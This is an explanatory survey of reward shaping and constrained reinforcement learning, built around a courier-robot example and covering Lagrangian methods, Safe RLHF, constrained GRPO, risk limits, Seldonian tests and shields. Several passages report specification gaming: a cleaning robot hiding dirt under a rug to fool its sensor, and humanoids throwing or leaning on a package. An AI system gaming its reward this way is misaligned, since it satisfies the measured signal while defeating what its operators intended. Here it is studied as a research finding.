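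When the operator scores each shift separately, it is simpler to apply the utility function to the real rewards first and then shape the single reward that results. Potential-based shaping then changes the return of every route by the same amount, so the middle route is still best for a robot rewarded with the lower of its two scores.

### Rewards written by people and language models

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* points out that most successful robotics projects have used direct rewards without the potential-based form. Engineers increasingly have language models write these rewards. Eureka, a 2023 method, has a model write reward code, trains agents on it and revises the code using numerical training results. Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA) also has a model watch videos of the trained robot.

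The videos helped when Lee and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package. The success rate didn't capture this problem because the package still reached the target. RDA's early robots also succeeded, but by leaning on the package with their torsos. The model detected this in the videos and changed the code to reward forward movement of the package only when both hands touched it.

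Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the hand-written rewards. Its success rate was slightly lower than Eureka's. The comparison may favour RDA, because a language model judged the final videos and RDA had used similar judgements to select its rewards. RDA's own rewards also conflicted in a basketball task, where the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

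The rule about both hands changes which policy is best. That was right in this case, because the original reward left out part of the instruction. But an engineer who makes such a change is revising the objectives, and the people who chose the trade-off should know.

*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes these choices easier to inspect by having a language model write a separate reward for each user requirement. The language model then adjusts the weights until the trained agent meets numerical targets. In five trials where the weight on energy use was deliberately set 500 times too large, the language model needed 5.2 rounds of adjustment on average to recover. A comparison method similar to Eureka tended to make small, random increases in the other weights instead of lowering the energy penalty, and needed many more rounds.

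### Why shaping does not guarantee safety

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, whether or not that policy is safe. If the courier's weights favour the fast route, good shaping only helps it learn sooner to drive with a margin of 1. The guarantee applies only to the best policy, which a network may not have reached when training stops.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated cleaning robot that earns rewards when a sensor detects less dirt. The robot can either carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Osei used potential-based shaping to guide the robot towards the dirt, but the trained robot hid two patches and took nothing to the bin. Better guidance could not correct this, because the sensor's reward did not distinguish between hiding dirt and removing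 it.

Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each patch the robot covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. The new robot covered nothing and took two of the four patches to the bin, but ended the episode still carrying a third. The penalty may not be the only cause of the improvement, because this robot also learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations and the robot largely went back to its old behaviour.

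Many papers also call such penalties "reward shaping", although the penalties are meant to change the best policy. A fixed penalty works like another weight, so it discourages unsafe behaviour but sets no limit on it. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) study tutoring software that can keep students engaged without teaching them anything. In their simplest simulation, an empty activity earns 1 and a useful lesson earns 0.6, so the empty activity remains the better choice with any penalty below 0.4. In a larger simulation with 25 concepts, varying the penalty from 0.05 to 5 made no difference. Fixed penalties did no better than unconstrained training in any of their settings. A large enough penalty would normally change the best policy, so the agents may also have had trouble learning it.

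Shaping methods that rank safety first do not guarantee a safe policy. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) sorts a robot's requirements into safety, target and comfort, and makes the reward for the less important ones depend on the more important ones. A robot thus earns little for comfort while it is unsafe. But HPRS is potential-based, so these rewards cancel over an episode, and the ranking can affect what the robot learns first but not which policy is best.

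*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) therefore uses HPRS only for target and comfort and treats safety as a separate constraint. The courier's designer could do the same by shaping only the delivery reward and applying the threshold of 4 to the real safety margin.

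## Training under constraints

An operator who wants the courier robot to keep a safety margin of at least 4 can look for suitable weights by trial and error, retraining the robot each time. In constrained training, the operator sets the threshold directly, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights automatically until the robot meets it.

### Costs and limits

The usual model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, and the standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary MDP with extra signals, called *costs*, and a limit for each. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do. A policy is *feasible* if its expected total of every cost stays within the limit, and the goal is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return:

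maximise return(π) subject to cost(π) ≤ limit

A minimum can be handled as a maximum by reversing the sign. Requiring a safety margin of at least 4 is the same as requiring the negative of the margin to be at most −4.

Because the limit applies to an average, the courier may mix routes. Its best feasible policy is the (7, 4) mixture, with two fast shifts for every careful one. Ordinary reinforcement learning never needs such mixtures because, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out, an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state without randomising or remembering the past.

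An agent under constraints may have to randomise, but not much. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if a problem with M constraints has a feasible policy, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than one that never randomises. The courier has one constraint, so randomising between two routes is enough. A second constraint, such as an energy limit, might require all three.

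### How the multiplier settles

With d for deliveries and s for the safety margin, the *Lagrangian* of the courier's problem is

L = d + λ(s − 4)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight that cannot be negative. The second term is a penalty when the margin is below 4 and a bonus when it is above. For any fixed λ the Lagrangian is a weighted sum, so a standard algorithm can maximise it. Fast scores 10 − 3λ, middle 6 and careful 1 + 6λ, so fast scores highest when λ is below 1 and careful scores highest when λ is above 1.

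After each shift, the program compares the margin with the threshold and updates the multiplier. With a step size of 0.1, the rule is

new λ = max(0, λ + 0.1 × (4 − s))

A fast shift therefore raises λ by 0.3, and a careful shift lowers it by 0.6. Starting from zero, the robot does the following:

| Shift | λ before | Fast scores | Careful scores | Route taken | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
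| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | fast | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 2.8 | fast | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | fast | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 6.4 | fast | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 8.2 | careful | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | fast | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 6.4 | fast | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 8.2 | careful | 0.6 |

From the third shift on, the robot repeats a cycle of two fast shifts and one careful shift, which averages (7, 4), without anyone having to work out the right proportions.

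The choice of step size still matters. At 0.01, the robot takes 34 fast shifts before its first careful one. At 1, it alternates between fast and careful shifts and averages (5.5, 5.5), which is safer than the operator asked for and gives up 1.5 deliveries a shift. The average is too safe because a careful shift would take λ from 3 to −3, but the rule stops at zero and so discards half of the decrease.

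### The duality gap

The highest Lagrangian score that any policy reaches is also an upper limit on what feasible policies can deliver. For a feasible policy, the term λ(s − 4) is never negative on average, so the policy's score is at least its deliveries. For the courier, this limit is 10 at λ = 0, 8.5 at λ = 0.5, 7 at λ = 1 and 13 at λ = 2. The lowest of these limits, 7, is exactly what the best mixture delivers.

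The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest such upper limit and the best feasible result. Here it is zero. If the operator forbids mixing, the best feasible route is the middle one, with 6 deliveries, and the gap is 1.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. The proof relies on convexity, as does Lu, Herman and Yu's result about weighted sums, and it implies that the best achievable return is a concave function of the threshold. Paternain and colleagues also showed that using neural networks loses little if the networks can closely approximate every policy. An error of ε in the policy can change how often the agent is in each state by up to ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99.

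This helps because finding the best multipliers is much simpler than finding a policy. There is one unknown per constraint, however large the network is, and the function being minimized is bowl-shaped, so it has no false minima. But Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not give a procedure. Computing the upper limit for even one choice of multipliers means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

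A further difficulty in the courier example is that fast and careful both score 7 at λ = 1, as does every mixture of them. An algorithm with the best multiplier can therefore still return "always fast", with a margin of 1. The best multiplier is λ = 1 for every threshold between 1 and 10, so the robot cannot use it to distinguish a required margin of 2 from one of 9. Lu, Herman and Yu found the same kind of tie with fixed weights.

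### The monitoring problem

Two years later, the same four researchers examined this difficulty in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They describe an agent that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at a base, R₀. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base.

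The solution is easy to find by hand. If the agent chooses between its two available moves with equal probability at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place. This meets both requirements exactly and leaves as much time as possible for the base.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂, and maximises the total reward.

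| Multipliers | What the agent does | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | returns to the base as often as it can | half its time is left for two regions that need a third each |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | stays in R₁ | never visits R₂ |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | stays in R₂ | never visits R₁ |
| Both exactly 1 | anything | every policy earns the same |

The right policy is optimal only in the last row, where every other policy is equally good. Training with fixed weights therefore either produces the wrong behaviour or gives the agent no basis for choosing between policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such cases are widespread, because constrained problems often need a randomised policy, which can be optimal for fixed multipliers only if it ties with other policies.

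Adjusting the multipliers during training does not produce the right policy either. In a simulation with 1,000 short runs, λ₁ kept crossing 1, and each time the agent switched between always leaving R₁ and always staying there. The agent did not spend a third of its time in R₁ in any of the plotted runs, although the average over all the runs was exactly a third.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the agent follows the best policy for the current multipliers and the updates never stop, its long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. Its return falls short of the best possible by at most B²/2 times the step size, where B is the largest amount by which a reward can differ from its threshold. For the courier, B is 6 and the step size is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees at least 5.2 deliveries a shift, and the robot makes 7.

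The guarantee applies to the sequence of policies as a whole, not to any individual policy. So an engineer who stops training and deploys the latest network may get a courier that always takes the fast route.

### Updating the multipliers while the agent runs

The remedy in the paper is to keep updating the multipliers after training ends. The policy receives them as an additional input, which is why the method is called state augmentation:

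1. During training, the program draws situations and multipliers at random.
2. It combines the rewards using those multipliers, and a standard algorithm trains the policy on the result.
3. Once the agent is in use, the multipliers start at zero.
4. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps. The program then raises the multiplier of each requirement that fell short and lowers those of the others.
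5. Step 4 repeats for as long as the agent operates.

The multipliers keep track of past constraint violations. In the courier example, λ divided by the step size is the total safety shortfall that the robot has not yet made up. When this shortfall grows large enough, the robot works a careful shift.

Ordinary Lagrangian training also produces correct averages if it never stops, but the network has to relearn its behaviour at every switch. In the monitoring problem, the policy changed about 8,000 runs after λ₁ exceeded 1. A policy that takes the multipliers as inputs can change at once. Saving every policy from training and picking one at random for each run also gives correct averages. This is easy with the courier's two routes but impractical with thousands of saved networks. Averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

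In a larger test, an agent moving around a square area had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four separate regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

The operator can also change the threshold without retraining. Subtracting a constant from the reward does not change which policy is best, so the threshold affects only the update rule. If the operator raises the courier's threshold from 4 to 6 between shifts, a fast shift adds 0.5 to λ and a careful one subtracts 0.4. The robot then settles into four fast shifts for every five careful ones and averages (5, 6).

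But the multiplier has to persist across shifts. If someone resets it every five shifts, the robot takes four fast shifts and one careful shift each time, so its average margin stays at 2.8 and it never makes up the shortfall.

### Other ways to meet a limit

Most constrained training still updates the multiplier only while the agent learns, and the cost then tends to swing above and below the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this by comparing the multiplier to a controller, such as one that regulates a heater. The ordinary rule adds up past violations. The penalty keeps growing until the cost is back within the limit, by which time it is too large, and the agent is overcautious until the penalty has shrunk again. Their rule adds two terms:

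λ = max(0, K_P × current violation + K_I × sum of past violations + K_D × latest rise in cost)

If K_P and K_I are both 0.1 and K_D is zero, the courier takes its first careful shift on day four instead of day five. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that have to reach goals without touching hazards, the proportional term removed most of the swings and the derivative term prevented the initial overshoot. Raising K_I alone also stopped the swings, but it made the penalty fluctuate so much that the robots earned less reward. If the rewards are multiplied by ten, the multiplier has to be ten times as large too. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by comparing the lengths of the reward and cost gradients, and the robots then learned in nearly the same way when the rewards were ten times larger or smaller.

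According to *CSPO* (2026), an algorithm called APPO begins to apply the penalty even earlier, before the cost reaches the limit. *CRPO* (2020) uses no multiplier at all. Each training step raises the return if the agent is within its limits and otherwise lowers a cost that is over its limit.

Achiam and colleagues wanted the limits to hold during training too, because a robot arm in a factory can injure people while it is still learning. Their method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect the return and the costs. It then picks the best change that keeps the estimated costs within their limits, looking only at policies close to the current one (the *trust region*). They prove that the new policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most

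√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any situation. This can be a very weak promise. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing. Actual violations may be much smaller than the bound. Still, Stooke and colleagues note that simple multiplier methods had done as well as CPO or better in an earlier Safety Gym comparison, and that CPO takes more computation. Newer methods such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) build on its steps.

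Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, let the operator describe a region of acceptable averages, as long as it is convex, meaning it has no dents. The region can include requirements that are hard to write as a simple limit, such as visiting all parts of a building about equally often. Like Mannor and Shimkin's steering approach, their algorithm chooses weights according to how the average so far misses the region. It then trains an ordinary agent on those weights, updates the average and repeats. The final policy picks one of the trained agents at random at the start of each episode. Halving the policy's distance from the region takes roughly four times as many rounds, and each round requires training an agent, so the method takes a lot of computation. It also only looks for a policy that meets the requirements, and doesn't maximise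 any objective. To find the courier's best mixture, the operator would have to keep the required margin at 4 and ask for at least 5 deliveries, then 7.5, then 6.25, and so on towards 7.

### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought constrained training to language models by combining it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a chatbot on people's judgements. They asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. Workers agreed on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 67% of the safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

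The researchers used these answers to train a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm. The cost model is meant to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The researchers originally wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of *every* answer at or below zero. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead and added a safety margin that the developer can adjust. A multiplier then rises and falls as it does for the courier. However, averaging allows many very harmless answers to offset a harmful one. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which is within a limit of zero.

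Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model, for three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. According to human labels, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The limit depends on a cost model that is less reliable than the human judges, and the third-round version misclassified about 14% of test answers.

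The Safe RLHF paper also compared its first round with training on seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is a little surprising, because once the multiplier settles, Lagrangian training is the same as training on a fixed weight. Either the changes in the multiplier during training helped, or some untested fixed weight would have done as well.

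*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal assurance of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates answers.

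Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, describe constrained training as preparing for the worst multiplier in a given range, and test their method on the Safe RLHF problem. They prove that this is equivalent to the constrained problem if the range includes the best multiplier. The courier example suggests that the range should extend past the best multiplier, which is 1 in that case. If the range stops at 1, always taking fast has a worst score of 7, the same as the feasible mixture's. If it extends to 2, fast's worst score drops to 4 and the mixture is clearly better. An engineer who caps the multiplier to keep training stable can therefore accidentally disable the constraint.

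### Constraints in GRPO

Safe RLHF trains with PPO. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapted the multiplier method to GRPO.

Each cost is a yes-or-no signal, such as whether the car left the road, so the limit is a rate. A limit of "at most 1% of runs" is easier to discuss than an average harm score. The multipliers and the weight on the main reward always sum to one, so a badly violated constraint can take up almost all the weight. GRPO then has to combine the reward and costs into one advantage, and the order of operations matters.

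If the program adds the weighted signals and then divides by the standard deviation of the total, the division can cancel the multiplier's effect. Suppose too many runs have left the road, and the weight on progress has dropped to 0.01. If every car in a group stays on the road, the runs differ only in progress. The standard deviation of their totals is then 0.01 times that of progress, and dividing by it restores progress to full strength. The update rewards speed as strongly as it would without the constraint.

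Constrained GRPO therefore normalizes each signal before applying the weights, as GDPO does:

A = λ_R × (normalized reward) − λ₁ × (normalized cost 1) − λ₂ × (normalized cost 2) − …

In the same group, progress now keeps its weight of 0.01. GDPO alters the operator's exchange rate, but this drawback matters less with a threshold, because nobody has chosen a rate and the multiplier keeps changing until the agent meets the limit. Girgis and colleagues accept that their update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly.

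They tested the method on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, with a 3-billion-parameter model that had already learned from recorded driving. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction in 99% of cases. The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to zero for any scene in which the car breaks a safety rule. The first stage uses real scenes, and the second uses synthetic ones that test whether the car can correct itself. On the hard test scenes, the results were:

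| Training | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 | No at-fault collision, stage 1 | On drivable area, stage 1 | Route progress, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after imitation | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 0.445 | 0.347 | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.968 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, adding first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 |
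| Constrained GRPO, normalizing first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

With equal weights, the car made more progress but broke the rules so often that it scored well below the original model. When the researchers tuned the weights to the original model's weaknesses, the score rose to at most 0.623, still below the original model's. Training directly on the benchmark's score gave 0.612. Girgis and colleagues attribute this result to the lack of a useful signal when any violation reduces the reward to zero.

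Constrained GRPO had the best first-stage score but made less progress than before training. It did not reach 99% on any of the three rules in these scenes, which are harder than its training scenes. PPO-Lagrangian, the same kind of constrained training with PPO, had the best second-stage score and fewer at-fault collisions in both stages. An operator who cares most about avoiding collisions might well prefer it.

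The multipliers behaved as expected from the argument about normalization. When the program added the signals before normalizing them, the drivable-area constraint received almost all the weight, yet the car still missed the target and kept increasing its progress. When the program normalized the signals first, the car's compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps. Later the collision rate worsened, and the weight moved to the collision constraint.

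Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Here the objective was to give short answers, with correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints. The 7-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Training | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, adding first | 73.1% | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalizing first | 88.7% | 257 |
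| PPO-Lagrangian | 89.1% | 328 |

GDPO's answers were half as long as the normalizing version's, so the two methods made different trade-offs, and the table does not show which is better at a given length. The comparison is fairer with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where both methods produced answers of about 295 tokens. Constrained GRPO got 71.2% of them right, and GDPO got 62.9%.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same design to robot arms that have to move objects without hitting obstacles. The robot practises in a video model that predicts the results of its actions, so its mistakes in training damage nothing. One network scores progress on the task and another estimates the probability of contact. A multiplier rises when the average predicted contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps of each simulated run exceeds 0.2. On the easier level of the test benchmark, the share of tasks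 completed without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. Because the limit of 0.2 is not a collision rate, an operator who wants at most one collision in a hundred tasks still has to find the right limit by testing.

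## What a safety guarantee covers

The courier robot trained under a constraint keeps its average safety margin at 4, yet on two shifts out of three the margin is 1. The training worked as intended, because the operator asked for an average. Five questions help to pin down what any safety guarantee promises:

- Does the limit hold on average, with high probability or in every episode?
- Does it hold during training or only afterwards?
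- Does it apply to the final policy or to an average over many policies?
- Does it hold in the real environment or in a model of it?
- Does it limit real harm or a score that is supposed to measure harm?

### Limits on the worst cases

An average can hide a bad situation as well as bad shifts. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained policies to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator. They allowed at most 5% of missions to break a limit, for example by losing a crewed aircraft. Two policies broke a limit in 3.4% and 3.9% of their test missions, so both met the 5% requirement on average. But each policy's violations all occurred in one of the five scenarios, where the rates were 17.0% and 19.5%. A separate cap on violations for each scenario would catch this, but only for scenarios that someone had listed.

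Within a single scenario, the operator can limit the worst episodes. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to do this. Let a shift's cost be 10 minus its safety margin, which gives 9 for fast, 6 for middle and 0 for careful.

A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost exceeds a threshold, for example by allowing it above 6 on at most 5% of shifts. This is equivalent to limiting the *value at risk*, the cost that 95% of shifts do not exceed, to 6. A chance constraint suits clear-cut failures such as collisions, but it does not limit how bad the worst 5% of shifts are.

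*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. Suppose the worst half of the courier's shifts may cost at most 6 on average. The mixture of fast and careful fails, because its worst half consists entirely of fast shifts, which cost 9. The best policy is to take the middle route every time, which makes 6 deliveries instead of 7. The middle route remains the best policy whenever the limit applies to less than the worst five sixths of shifts.

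With Z for the cost of an episode, the formula is

CVaR = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α)

Here 1 − α is the share of cases counted as the worst. For the mixture and the worst half, the formula gives 10 at ν = 6 and reaches its minimum of 9 at ν = 9. It turns an average over the worst cases into an average over all cases, so Chow and colleagues can apply the Lagrangian method, adjusting ν along with the policy and the multiplier. The agent also has to keep track of the cost so far.

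They prove that their algorithms converge, but only to a *locally* optimal policy, one that no small change improves. The proof assumes that episodes have a maximum length and that some policy stays strictly within the limit. Learning is slower when the limit applies to a smaller share of the worst shifts, because only five shifts in every hundred provide data about the worst 5%.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses α inconsistently, with one formula averaging the worst α of outcomes and another averaging the worst 1 − α. An operator who enters 0.05 to limit the average over the worst 5% of shifts may instead limit the average over the worst 95%. The courier would then take the fast route on 63% of its shifts, almost as often as under a limit on the plain average.

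### A budget for every episode

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) aims to keep the agent within the limit in every episode. Each episode starts with a safety budget. After every step, the program subtracts that step's safety cost and gives the agent the remaining budget as an extra input. The agent receives its normal reward until its total safety costs exceed the budget, after which it receives a large penalty at every step instead.

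If the penalty for overspending is infinite, any policy that has a chance of overspending has an infinitely bad expected return. So if the best policy's expected return is finite, that policy stays within budget with probability one. A program has to use a finite penalty, which only approximates an infinite one. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches the infinite-penalty value as the penalty grows, if the rewards and the environment meet mild continuity conditions.

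A budget of 6 per shift rules out the courier's fast route and leaves the middle route as the best choice. But if an episode lasts three shifts and has a budget of 18, the robot can use exactly that budget with two fast shifts and one careful shift. It then averages (7, 4) again while staying within the limit in every episode. The operator therefore has to decide over what period a careful shift may make up for a fast one, just as when choosing whether to score averages or episodes.

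In a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, the trained Sauté policies stayed within budget in every test run, while policies trained with Lagrangian training or CPO exceeded it in some runs. An average limit can go wrong even when the environment has no randomness. In a double pendulum task, the policies trained on averages prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

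In Safety Gym, a few Sauté runs also exceeded the budget. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty to 100 reduced the number of violations, but some returned at penalties of 10,000 or more, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

They also tried a CVaR limit with α = 0.01 to approximate a limit on every episode, but many runs still went over budget. Under their paper's formula, α = 0.01 would cover the worst 99% of runs rather than the worst 1%, so this comparison means little unless their code used the other convention.

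Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, and Sootla and colleagues have not worked out how to handle several constraints. The extra input gives the agent more situations to learn about, but the operator can change the budget after training. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60.

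### Tests before release

No finite number of test runs can show that a policy never fails. A policy that fails in 5% of runs has just under a 5% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. So it takes at least 59 clean runs to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%. A hundred clean runs lower that limit to about 3%.

*Seldonian algorithms* build such a test into training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named them after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure g of bad behaviour, which is above zero when a policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated error rate δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

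P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate policy on the first part.
3. Use the second part to compute a cautious upper estimate of the candidate's average cost.
4. Return the candidate if this estimate is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The upper estimate is the average cost in the test plus a safety allowance, which grows with the variation between runs and shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Suppose the courier mixes the fast and careful routes, and the operator tests it on 200 shifts with δ = 5%. It passes if it took the fast route on at most 121 shifts, whereas an average margin of 4 would allow 133. A courier that aims for a margin of exactly 4 will therefore usually fail. To pass reliably, it has to give up more than half a delivery per shift, though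 a longer test would reduce this loss.

The 95% is the operator's confidence in the test, not the share of shifts that are safe. A courier with 121 fast shifts passes even though its margin was 1 on about 60% of its shifts. To limit the number of bad shifts, the operator has to define g in terms of them, for example as the share of shifts with a margin below 4, minus 5%.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose how much insulin to inject before a meal, and bad behaviour meant making dangerously low blood sugar more common than under the patient's initial treatment. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that did this, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data. Because the guarantee is relative to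 the initial treatment, it offers little protection if that treatment is already dangerous. Thomas and colleagues say their framework also does not cover bad behaviour that the user never considered.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the same steps to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a model for helpfulness under a deliberately strict limit on harm, then tests it on prompts held back from training. The test uses Student's t-test, which is exact only if the average cost is normally distributed, though this is a reasonable approximation with many prompts. Like Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF limits only the average cost, and its guarantee does not cover users whose prompts differ from the test prompts.

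The error rate applies to one run of the procedure. If an engineer trains 20 unsafe candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing its own test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that would break a safety rule. If the courier has a map showing that the fast route's margin is only 1, the shield can remove that route from the choices. The shield also protects people during training. A good shield looks ahead, because a safe turn may lead into a street with no safe way out. The shield needs a model of what each action will do, and its guarantee is limited by how accurate that model is.

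Bagci and colleagues used a simple version of this idea. Planned routes can be checked for closed airspace before take-off, so their program could remove any that crossed it from the main strike group's choices. None of the 6,000 test missions planned by the Lagrangian policies with this filter entered closed airspace. Without the filter, policies trained by the same method entered it in 76 of 3,000 missions when they sampled plans from their learned probabilities. But the filter did nothing to prevent aircraft losses. When each policy used its most probable plan, the filtered policies broke some limit in 203 of 3,000 missions, compared with 12 for the unfiltered ones.

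For risks that nobody can calculate in advance, Bagci and colleagues trained five networks to predict how likely a plan was to break a limit. Their policy, HardNet-PPO, could choose only plans that all five networks rated below a threshold, and it could always cancel the mission. It kept the measured violation rate within 5% in every scenario and every training run, and its most probable plans broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 missions. They stress that this is not a formal guarantee, because the networks can be wrong. The policy also broke limits in about 4% of its training missions, because it had to try some plans outside the approved set to learn which plans were too risky.

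Staying safe also meant completing less work here. HardNet-PPO cancelled the mission or turned back about 26% of the time. In two scenarios a safe and effective plan existed, but the policy found one in only one of six attempts. A policy that always cancels has no violations, so an operator should look at the violation rate and the amount of work done together.

### The policy that people actually use

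A safety guarantee for a policy that randomizes its choices does not carry over to a version that always makes the most probable choice, or the reverse. The courier's (7, 4) policy takes the fast route with probability 2/3. Developers often remove such randomness at deployment, which here would make the courier take the fast route every time, with a margin of 1. In the air-mission tests, however, randomness led to more violations. The unfiltered Lagrangian policies broke a limit in 12 of 3,000 missions when they used their most probable plan and in 174 when they picked plans at random.

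A guarantee may also apply only to an average over all the policies that training produced. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) avoids small violations by training against a slightly tighter constraint. For the courier, this would mean training for a margin of 4.1 when the real requirement is 4, and making 0.1 fewer deliveries per shift as a result.

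"Zero violation" here means that the *expected* total meets the limit, so individual episodes can still exceed it. The result holds for problems with finitely many states and actions, and it requires a simulator that can show what happens after any action in any state. The amount of data needed to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible grows roughly as 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes about four times as much data, compared with 32 times for the earlier zero-violation method.

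Bai and colleagues' algorithm averages how often each action occurs in each state over the whole of training, then turns these frequencies into a single policy. If the agent chose the fast action twice as often as the careful one in a given state, the final policy chooses the fast action there with probability 2/3. This works with a table of states and actions, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* points out that it does not work with the parameters of a large language model.

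### When the environment changes

Suppose fog reduces the safety margin of every route by 1. The courier trained in clear weather still takes the fast route on two shifts out of three, and its average margin falls to 3. To guarantee an average of 4 in fog, the operator has to require 5 in clear weather, which reduces deliveries from 7 to 6. If the fog is thicker than expected, even this guarantee fails.

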